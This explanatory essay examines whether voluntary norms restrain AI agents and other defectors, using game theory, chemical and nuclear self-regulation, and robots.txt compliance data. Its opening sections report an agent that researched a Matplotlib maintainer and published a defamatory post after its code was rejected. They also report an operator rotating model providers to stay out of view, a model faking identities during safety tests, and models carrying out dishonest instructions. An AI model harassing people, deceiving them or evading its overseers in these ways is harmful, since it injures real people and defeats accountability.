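# How far norm-following by reputable actors protects against AI systems that defect

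## When a voluntary rule protects and when one defector is enough

A voluntary norm is a rule that someone asks others to follow, with no law or technical barrier to compel them. Website owners, for example, use a text file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Security researchers who find a software flaw keep it secret under an embargo until a fix is ready. In 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Rules like these work while most of the people and organisations they apply to choose to obey. Economists have long asked how much protection remains when some refuse. The question is more pressing now that the one refusing may be an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing or running code, with little human direction.

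Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, ran into such an agent in February 2026. People download the library about 130 million times a month, and volunteers maintain it. A surge of poor AI-written code had been taking up their time, so they had adopted a rule that any new code must have a human behind it who can show that they understand the change. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code anyway, through a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must accept before it enters the library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, routinely closed the request. According to Shambaugh's own account, in the Longterm Wiki's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information, and published a post that blamed the refusal on ego, prejudice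 and fear of competition. The post mixed facts with invented details. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the episode to 11 February and lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. According to a later post in Shambaugh's series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026), the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw all its activity. The agent kept running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh.

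Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the library because a human has to accept every change. Matplotlib's current *Contributing guide* tells people not to let bots or agents open pull requests or comment, and warns that the project may ban offenders or report them to GitHub, which hosts the project. These sanctions are weaker, because a ban applies to an account and an operator can open another. NumPy's *AI Policy* sets much the same rule for a related Python library, requiring a human to check the code and submit it.

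A reputable actor is an organisation or person with a lasting, known identity who could lose business or standing. A defector is anyone, human or machine, who breaks a norm that others keep. A free rider benefits from others' compliance without taking on the burden of complying. Defectors are often free riders, but someone who leaks a secret for attention is not, because the leak ends the benefit for everybody. Attribution means tracing an action to the person or organisation responsible for it. A backstop is whatever enforces a norm when goodwill fails: a technical block, a contract, a lawsuit, a regulator or exclusion from a group.

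### Who defects

Sometimes an organisation decides to ignore a norm, as when a company sends its crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) to pages that website owners have asked crawlers, through robots.txt, not to visit. Pressure on the company then reaches the people who made the decision. In other cases, a user directs an agent to break a norm that the agent's developer respects. The developer's good reputation protects nobody unless its software refuses the order or lets others trace the act to the user. An agent may also break a norm against its operator's wishes. No human chose to break the norm in that case, so a threat can only make the operator supervise more closely next time.

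The Matplotlib case shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether an agent acted on its own. Shambaugh's post gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Shambaugh cites two signs that the agent acted alone: it was active for 59 hours straight, and its long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched them. The case for this is weaker because the operator is anonymous and nobody outside has logs of anything beyond the agent's actions on GitHub.

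Those odds concern the attack, but responsibility for the code submission is clearer. According to the operator, the agent had orders to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests, so a human directed the breach of Matplotlib's rule, whether or not that human had read it. The operator also hadn't clearly forbidden the attack that followed. The agent's standing instructions included "Don't stand down", and when it reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually told it to answer them itself.

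### How contributions combine

How much damage a single defector can do depends on how individual efforts combine into shared protection. Economists call such protection a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways of combining efforts in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city wall. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, so the wall's strength depends on the builder who made the least effort. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) writes this as X = min xᵢ, meaning that the community's protection X equals the smallest contribution xᵢ that any member makes. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest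 matters, so one good builder is enough.

Some voluntary norms reduce harm a little each time another actor follows them. Each crawler that stays away from a website reduces the load on its server, and each agent that leaves Matplotlib alone saves a volunteer some reading. Keeping a secret depends on everyone who knows it, because one person can reveal it. Finding a flaw is closer to a "best shot" case, because one person who reports it may be enough to get it fixed.

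Where harm adds up, there is still a complication. Defectors may do some of what the compliers gave up, and the share that they take over is the displacement, d. Let c be the compliance rate, here the share of the harmful activity that compliers would otherwise have carried out, and set the harm at 1 when nobody complies. Then

harm left = (1 − c) + c·d

If compliers account for a share c of the harmful activity, and others take over a fraction d of what the compliers give up, the share of harm left is (1 − c) + c·d. The first term is what the defectors were doing anyway, and the second is the activity compliers gave up that others took over. To illustrate with invented numbers, let c = 0.9. With no displacement, the harm left is 0.10. With d = 0.3, it is 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37, nearly four times as much. Raising c to 0.99 then lowers the harm only to about 0.31, while halving d lowers it to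 about 0.24. At d = 1, compliance only changes who does the harm. Displacement tends to be high when customers can easily take the same request to another supplier, and a defector with cheap agents has more capacity to serve them.

Voluntary rules protect secrets less well, because one party who talks is enough to reveal them. Suppose 100 parties know about a flaw and each keeps quiet with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The secret holds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If each party's reliability rises to 0.999, the probability rises to 0.90. But if one of those 100 parties is as likely to talk as not, it falls to 0.45, and it can't exceed 0.5 however reliable the other 99 are. These figures assume independence. If all the parties store the secret in the same insecure system, their failures are correlated, and multiplying the probabilities no longer gives the right answer.

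In Varian's model, each party weighs the value it gets from a working system against the cost of its own effort. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own effort alone. Under the total-effort rule, where everyone's efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, where the lowest effort decides, nobody gains by doing more than the party doing the least, so the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. If costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low cost of effort, which helps under total effort, and someone with a very high cost, which hurts under weakest link. If all the parties are identical, adding more of them does no harm in Varian's weakest-link case, but it does make a secret harder to keep, because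 each additional person is another who might let it slip.

A builder who shirks under the weakest-link rule lowers the wall for himself as well, so he is less tempted to free ride than under the other rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as theory predicts, the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But this incentive works only on parties who want the wall to stand. Someone who places no value on it, or who profits from a breach, contributes nothing, and in Varian's model everyone else's best reply is then to contribute nothing too.

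The law can fix some of this. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, a court has to set a level of due care and charge those who fell below it, because making a party pay whenever the system fails is not enough. The standard also gives the parties a common level to aim for among the many they might settle on. A published norm can provide that common level without a court if everyone involved wants the protection. But a court can make a careless party pay only if someone finds out who it was.

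### Why a self-interested actor complies

A company can keep a norm for reasons that have nothing to do with virtue. Let g be what it gains by defecting, p the chance that others catch and identify it, and L the future loss in customers, contracts or standing if they do. Compliance pays as long as

g < p·L

Suppose g = 10 and L = 1,000. If p, the chance of getting caught, is 5%, the expected loss is 50 and the company complies. If p is 0.5%, the expected loss is 5, and the same company facing the same penalty gains more by defecting. The switch comes at p = 1%, where the expected loss equals g.

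Cheap, anonymous agents affect every term. They raise g, the defector's gain minus the cost of the effort. Few people would spend days researching a stranger over a rejected piece of code, but an agent can do so for very little money, and one operator can run many agents. Shambaugh described harassment of this kind as "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". An attacker model in Varian's paper applies here. If defence costs little relative to what the defender has at stake, and attack costs a lot relative to what the attacker hopes to win, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Agents that lower the cost of attack can bring about this second case, unless they lower the cost of defence as much.

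The chance p is the chance that someone notices the breach multiplied by the chance that someone traces it to a person or organisation with something to lose. In the Matplotlib case anyone online could read the post, but the operator stayed anonymous. Even noticing that an agent is at work can be difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that most do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI. It also found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A few companies could therefore in principle see much of what agents do, but when an operator rotates between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, each provider sees only part of that agent's activity. Agents can also invent identities. An Anthropic model used fake ones to deceive real people during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Egypt Independent's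 *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026).

L is large for an established company, which stands to lose years of future business, but for an agent with a throwaway account it may be little more than the price of another account. If that price is 5 and the gain is still 10, the agent still gains by defecting even when detection is certain.

A good reputation can also make defection more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that sells services and collects ratings. Clients entrust more business to an agent with a better and longer record. At each point the agent can work honestly, or it can take part of the value it holds, ruin its record and start again from a worse position at some cost. A good record therefore raises both L, because the agent has more to lose, and g, because it has more to take. Which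 increase is greater depends largely on how quickly a new identity can earn trust. If it can do so quickly, reputation alone may not keep the agent honest.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves. When nobody knows who runs the agent, a deposit has an advantage over reputation because whoever holds the money can keep it without finding the owner, so only the chance of detection matters. However, honest agents have to tie up money too, and somebody has to judge who misbehaved.

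### Disposable identities

If a defector can drop a bad name and return under a new one, the effects extend well beyond the defector. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied these effects in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a game meant to represent internet communities. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

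When players have permanent names, they can easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the last round, and punishing the rest. When players can change names freely, this fails because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. In theory, the community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

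Making newcomers earn good treatment does work. Veterans cooperate with each other but sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to put up with it. Anyone who takes a new name is then treated as a newcomer again, so veterans have a reason to protect the reputation they have. Friedman and Resnick found the same practice in ordinary life. A seller on the auction site eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to a known customer at once. Matplotlib has a mild version of this practice, asking first-time contributors not to open a second pull request until the project has dealt with their first.

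The dues lower the average payoff per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The payoff is about 0.95 when a tenth leave and 0.86 when a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better. Their proof covers α below 0.3, so it does not apply to a population in which most participants appear for one task and then leave. The loss is modest, but it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

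An entry fee works poorly when players differ in wealth. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do, and α is 0.1. Cheating once gains a player 1, so the fee has to be about 100 to deter the rich. Poor players will stay out at that price, because they can expect to earn at most 10 from the game over a lifetime. If the fee were low enough for them to join, rich players could cheat and pay it again. A well-funded operator with a thousand agents is in the same position as the rich players.

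Today's agent registries do not come close to charging a deterrent fee. ERC-8004 is a standard that lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain and lets others leave feedback about it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain, is enough to fabricate a reputation there, and that manipulation through multiple fake identities was widespread. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 registered identities by 1 September 2026, and 505,567 pieces of feedback that came from only 21,872 addresses. Friedman and Resnick took a public record of past conduct for granted, but an agent can forge that record cheaply.

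Their remedy was a pseudonym that its holder cannot replace. A trusted intermediary issues each person one certificate per community, signing it with a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that keeps the intermediary from seeing which pseudonym the certificate belongs to. Others can then judge the pseudonym by its record without learning who is behind it. Participants treat anyone without a certificate as a cheat, so honest players have good reason to use one, and cooperation returns to nearly the level it would reach with permanent names.

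For AI agents, the industry has mostly preferred plain identification. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a baseline of "no anonymous agents", under which vendors tie every agent to a verified human or organisation, but examines designs that would hide the owner from all business partners and reveal it only to a lawful authority. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. Even with better cryptography, registration works only where people can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. Matplotlib can reject a pull request from such an agent, but Shambaugh had no way to block a blog post.

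### Conviction and habit

The condition g < p·L describes an actor who keeps rules only when doing so benefits them. Many people keep them because they think it right, or because they always have. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises experiments in which participants rolled a die, reported the result and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported it themselves, 95% told the truth, although they could have earned more by lying. A population like that is close to ideal when the total harm is the sum of the harm each person does. But if a hundred people share a secret that any one of them could leak, the chance that all of them belong to the honest 95% is about 0.6%.

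The same research, 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, suggests that honesty of this sort weakens when people delegate the task to a machine. About 75% stayed honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report, but only 12–16% did when they just had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People in the second group didn't have to tell a lie or order one, and neither does an operator who gives an agent a broad aim and leaves it to decide how to achieve it.

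A human assistant may refuse a dishonest instruction. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out fully dishonest requests 42% of the time, and the model GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. In a tax-evasion game, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments are old, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. The figures for the people giving the orders do not depend on the model in the same way. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was a line in the user's own prompt that explicitly forbade cheating in that task, but a user who wants the extra money has no reason to write it.

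## Voluntary safety programmes in the chemical and nuclear industries

Unlike a participant who cheats in the die-roll experiments, a chemical or nuclear company that neglects safety puts its competitors' reputations at risk too. Both industries founded voluntary safety programmes after a disaster. Chemical makers started Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

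### What chemical makers promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). A company with clean plants therefore suffered for a careless competitor's accidents and could do little about it alone.

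Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required activities rather than results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but no code set an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

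The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another, so the association could not easily fine members instead. It took an approach that one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relying on meetings where executives from leading companies could embarrass the laggards.

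Campaigners twice telephoned member facilities to check one of their promises, which was to make their safety and environmental policies public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 facilities and asked nine questions about these policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine questions, which is about one in ten of the facilities called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information. By then the association had added reviews by industry peers, but these did not check emissions or look for breaches of the law.

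### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report. They studied 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated each plant's expected emissions for each year from its size and branch of the industry. They then scored each plant by the gap between its actual and expected emissions. About a tenth of the firms belonged to the programme, but they owned roughly a third of the plants.

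Members' plants were dirtier than expected for their size and branch of the industry, and they improved more slowly than non-members' plants. The difference in improvement was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence that the programme made members worse is therefore weak, but there was no sign in either test that it made them better.

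The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production. The association could truthfully report that its members' emissions were falling, even if the programme had not contributed to the decline.

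### The label as cover

A company with dirty plants has good reasons to join a programme like this. It may learn from cleaner companies. It may also want protection, because outsiders who cannot see inside its plants may take membership as a sign of care, and after an accident its lawyers can cite the codes as accepted practice. Adverse selection is the economists' term for cases where the worst risks are the keenest to join. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which a company makes less effort once membership protects it. Both create free riders inside the programme, in addition to the companies that never joined but still benefited from the industry's better reputation.

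The Responsible Care label does seem to have protected reputations. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care existed. This could have happened without members misleading anyone. If they had become safer in ways that the emissions data do not capture, outsiders had reason to treat one firm's accident as weaker evidence about the others.

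Selection also makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If companies that struggle to cut pollution are the ones that join, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme reduces their pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to end up in the programme, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a company's plants, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for signs of this.

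In their draft, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, a plain comparison showed members' air pollution per employee about 20% above that of non-members. With the instruments, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer significant, so most of it came from differences in who joined. The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms. In that version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The change between versions casts doubt on the exact size of the effect, but membership did not reduce pollution on average in either one.

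### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even that smaller effect would save about $180 million a year. They counted serious accidents, those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, as they explain in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

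The same companies, under the same codes, may have become safer but no cleaner because accidents hurt them more than emissions do and are easier to notice. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers and becomes widely known. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and noticing that a plant emits more than it should takes statistical work like King and Lenox's. In the condition g < p·L, skimping on accident prevention therefore has a smaller g (the company gains less) and a larger p (it is more likely to get caught). This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

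The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents from the programme. Perhaps only the early members had benefited, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. He says his research with Lenox helped bring about the reform.

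Two studies of third-party certification compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, which removes trends common to the whole industry. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

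These results do not show that outside audits are useless. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, the auditors checked that a company had a management system and could show progress, but did not hold it to any level of emissions. The programme also added little to what the law required by 2002, when government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also requires outside audits, in which certified facilities cut their pollution more than others.

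### Peer inspection in nuclear power

Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the situation after Three Mile Island: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The utilities founded the institute in December 1979, two months after the presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards.

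The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest description of the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in its January 2011 report, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks on preparation and review. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

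Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

Grades also affected insurance costs, because the utilities' mutual insurer could see them and charged the best plants lower premiums. The insurer required a utility either to belong to INPO or to show equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have risked losing its cover.

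The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backed up INPO's efforts. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. Extra inspections, meetings and letters did not fix them. INPO's concerns then led the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case earned INPO a reputation for toughness, but years of peer pressure had failed to fix the plant's problems before the regulator acted.

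### Who deserves the credit?

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, credits INPO with transforming nuclear safety, but not with doing so alone. As King and Lenox note, Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The National Commission reports that the nuclear industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and had cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its 1980s level. But these before-and-after figures don't isolate INPO's effect, because every utility was a member, leaving no non-members to compare with, and regulation changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points to the new rules and stricter enforcement that followed the accident, and attributes any safety culture the industry had to the protest movements against nuclear plants.

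The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial. It reports in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that NRC inspectors found about as many problems as the plants' own testing programmes did, although those programmes should in theory have left nothing for the inspectors to find. This suggests that the regulator was catching a good deal that the industry missed, though the comparison covers only the owners' tests and not INPO's inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) also credits the NRC with restoring a good safety culture at several plants, while arguing that the NRC's own culture was at least as bad as theirs had been.

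### How the two programmes differed

INPO had so few members that their chief executives could meet in one room. Responsible Care had between 130 and 160 members in King and Lenox's sample, and most chemical firms never joined. INPO sent inspectors to look for breaches, while chemical companies assessed their own compliance until 2005. A nuclear utility that ignored INPO risked higher insurance premiums, loss of coverage and a visit from the NRC, whereas a chemical company that ignored the codes risked little more than an uncomfortable meeting. Utilities also had less to gain from neglecting safety, because government regulation limited competition between them.

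Shared losses explain less of the difference, because both industries had them. Bhopal hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with Union Carbide, much as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear utility. But companies mainly shared the losses from disasters, which gave chemical companies much more reason to press one another about explosions than about routine emissions.

Comparing only two programmes can't show which of these differences mattered most, because INPO had the advantage on nearly all of them. The 2005 reform comes closest to testing a single difference, because it gave Responsible Care outside auditors without a stronger penalty. Researchers detected no effect, which could mean that penalties matter most or that the auditors were checking the wrong thing.

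The National Commission concluded that an industry's own policing can supplement but not replace a regulator, and cited two cases in which relying on a voluntary programme failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The National Commission chose both cases as warnings, so they do not show how often such programmes fail.

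## Which web crawlers obey robots.txt

Researchers who studied website server logs found that the training crawlers of several large AI companies obeyed robots.txt almost perfectly, while some other bots hardly obeyed it at all. A website owner has only these logs to check whether crawlers comply, whereas INPO could send inspectors into a nuclear plant. The logs record the pages that visitors requested and the name each visitor gave, but many visitors give no recognisable name, so nobody can tell whose crawlers they are.

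### How the file works

Website owners began using robots.txt in 1994, mainly to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. It remained an informal convention until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309. The file sits at a fixed address on each site, such as example.com/robots.txt, and a short one might look like this:

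```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. The slash after "Disallow" covers every page on the site, so the owner is asking GPTBot to fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name, and those may fetch anything except the pages under /drafts/.

A crawler that follows the standard downloads robots.txt first, finds the rules that apply to its name and skips the pages they exclude. The server will send a page to anyone who requests it, whatever the file contains, and RFC 9309 warns site owners not to treat the file as access control. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, argues that publishers now expect a simple statement of preference to serve as a licensing system.

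A crawler gives its name in the user-agent string, a line of text it sends with each request. The crawler's operator writes that line, and a server cannot verify it (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse*). A scraper can therefore claim to be GPTBot or an ordinary Chrome browser.

Some names that site owners list in robots.txt do not belong to any crawler. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google-Extended. Google's main crawler collects pages for its search engine, so a site that blocked it would disappear from search results. An owner who disallows Google-Extended instead still lets the crawler in, but asks Google not to train AI on the pages it collects. Server logs look the same whether or not Google keeps its promise to honor that request, so none of the measurements below can test it.

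### How many sites use it against AI

Most websites have not opted out of AI training, but popular ones often have. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that had opted out, nearly always through robots.txt, ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% had opted out.

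The national opt-out rates are probably too low. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that exclude that crawler rarely appear in them. Slovakia publishes a full register of its domains, and 4.30% of sites in a random sample from it opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list.

The share of popular sites that disallow AI crawlers depends on which sites the researchers chose. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular for two years. By October 2024, 12–14% of the very largest and 8–10% of the rest had fully disallowed at least one AI crawler. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* surveyed 11,100 leading sites and found that 8.4% disallowed GPTBot, though Zyte sells scraping services and has an interest in an open web. News publishers restrict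 crawlers far more often. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, lists 194 of 504 publishers (38%) as blocking GPTBot.

Counting the sites that opt out can understate the effect on AI companies, because those sites tend to hold more text. Longpre and colleagues audited three collections of training data in 2024. According to Lawenda, they found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample.

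Liu and colleagues counted 484 sites that removed explicit restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Sites that restrict AI crawlers may also lose readers. PPC Land (2026) reports a Rutgers and Wharton study in which news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

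Many people who would like to opt out don't know how. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% of them doubted that AI companies would obey. Among 38 artists who knew about the file and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. The survey recruited mostly North American artists through professional networks, so they may not be typical of people who publish online.

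Even artists who know how robots.txt works may be unable to edit it. Liu and colleagues also looked at 1,182 artists' websites, and most used hosting services that do not let customers change the file. Squarespace, the most common host, offered a setting to disallow AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

Defaults make a much larger difference. Only 0.19% of the live Squarespace sites in Lawenda's data used the button. Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops, opts its customers out of AI training unless they change the setting, and 60–67% of its shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary carry the opt-out. That default produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. An owner whose shop carries the opt-out may never have chosen it, and it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's choice.

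### One site with four sets of rules

Kim and colleagues at Duke University studied how bots respond to different robots.txt rules and presented the results at the Internet Measurement Conference in 2025. Their data covered 36 university websites and 130 bots that declared who they were. On one live site, they put up four versions of robots.txt in turn, each stricter than the last, and watched the log. After a baseline version, the file asked bots to pause between requests (a "crawl delay"), then to visit only a limited part of the site, and finally to stay away altogether.

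They gave each bot a compliance ratio for each rule:

compliance ratio = requests that kept to the rule ÷ all requests from that bot

Under the crawl delay, a request complied if the bot had waited long enough since its previous one. Under limited access, a request complied if it was for a permitted page. Under the total ban, bots were allowed to request only robots.txt itself. A bot that read the file and left therefore scored 1.0, while one that read it once and then took four pages scored 0.20, because only one of its five requests complied.

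The average ratio was 0.62 for the crawl delay, 0.31 for limited access and 0.26 for the total ban. Under the ban, individual bots differed enormously:

| Visitor | Operator | Compliance ratio under the total ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 1.0 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 1.0 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 1.0 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 0.20 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0.03 |
| Headless browsers (browsers run by a program, with no visible window) | Various | 0.01 |

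The falling averages suggest that bots obey strict rules less than mild ones, but some of the drop could happen even if no bot read robots.txt. A bot that makes one request an hour would comply with a short crawl delay by accident, but not with a ban on the entire site. The crawl delay also isn't part of RFC 9309, so a bot can ignore it and still follow the standard.

GPTBot scored 1.0 under the total ban but only 0.31 under limited access. If OpenAI meant to ignore robots.txt, it would have had little reason to obey the strictest version. One possible cause is caching. Crawlers reuse a saved copy of the file, which the standard generally allows for up to a day, so GPTBot may have collected pages using an older, more permissive version. That could have lowered its score under the total ban too, but only if it had visited soon after the change. Another possible cause is software errors, since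 a crawler has to check each address against the rules under a partial ban but can simply leave under a total one. Interpreting these files is error-prone, and Liu and colleagues estimated a 10% error rate for a program that other researchers had written to do it.

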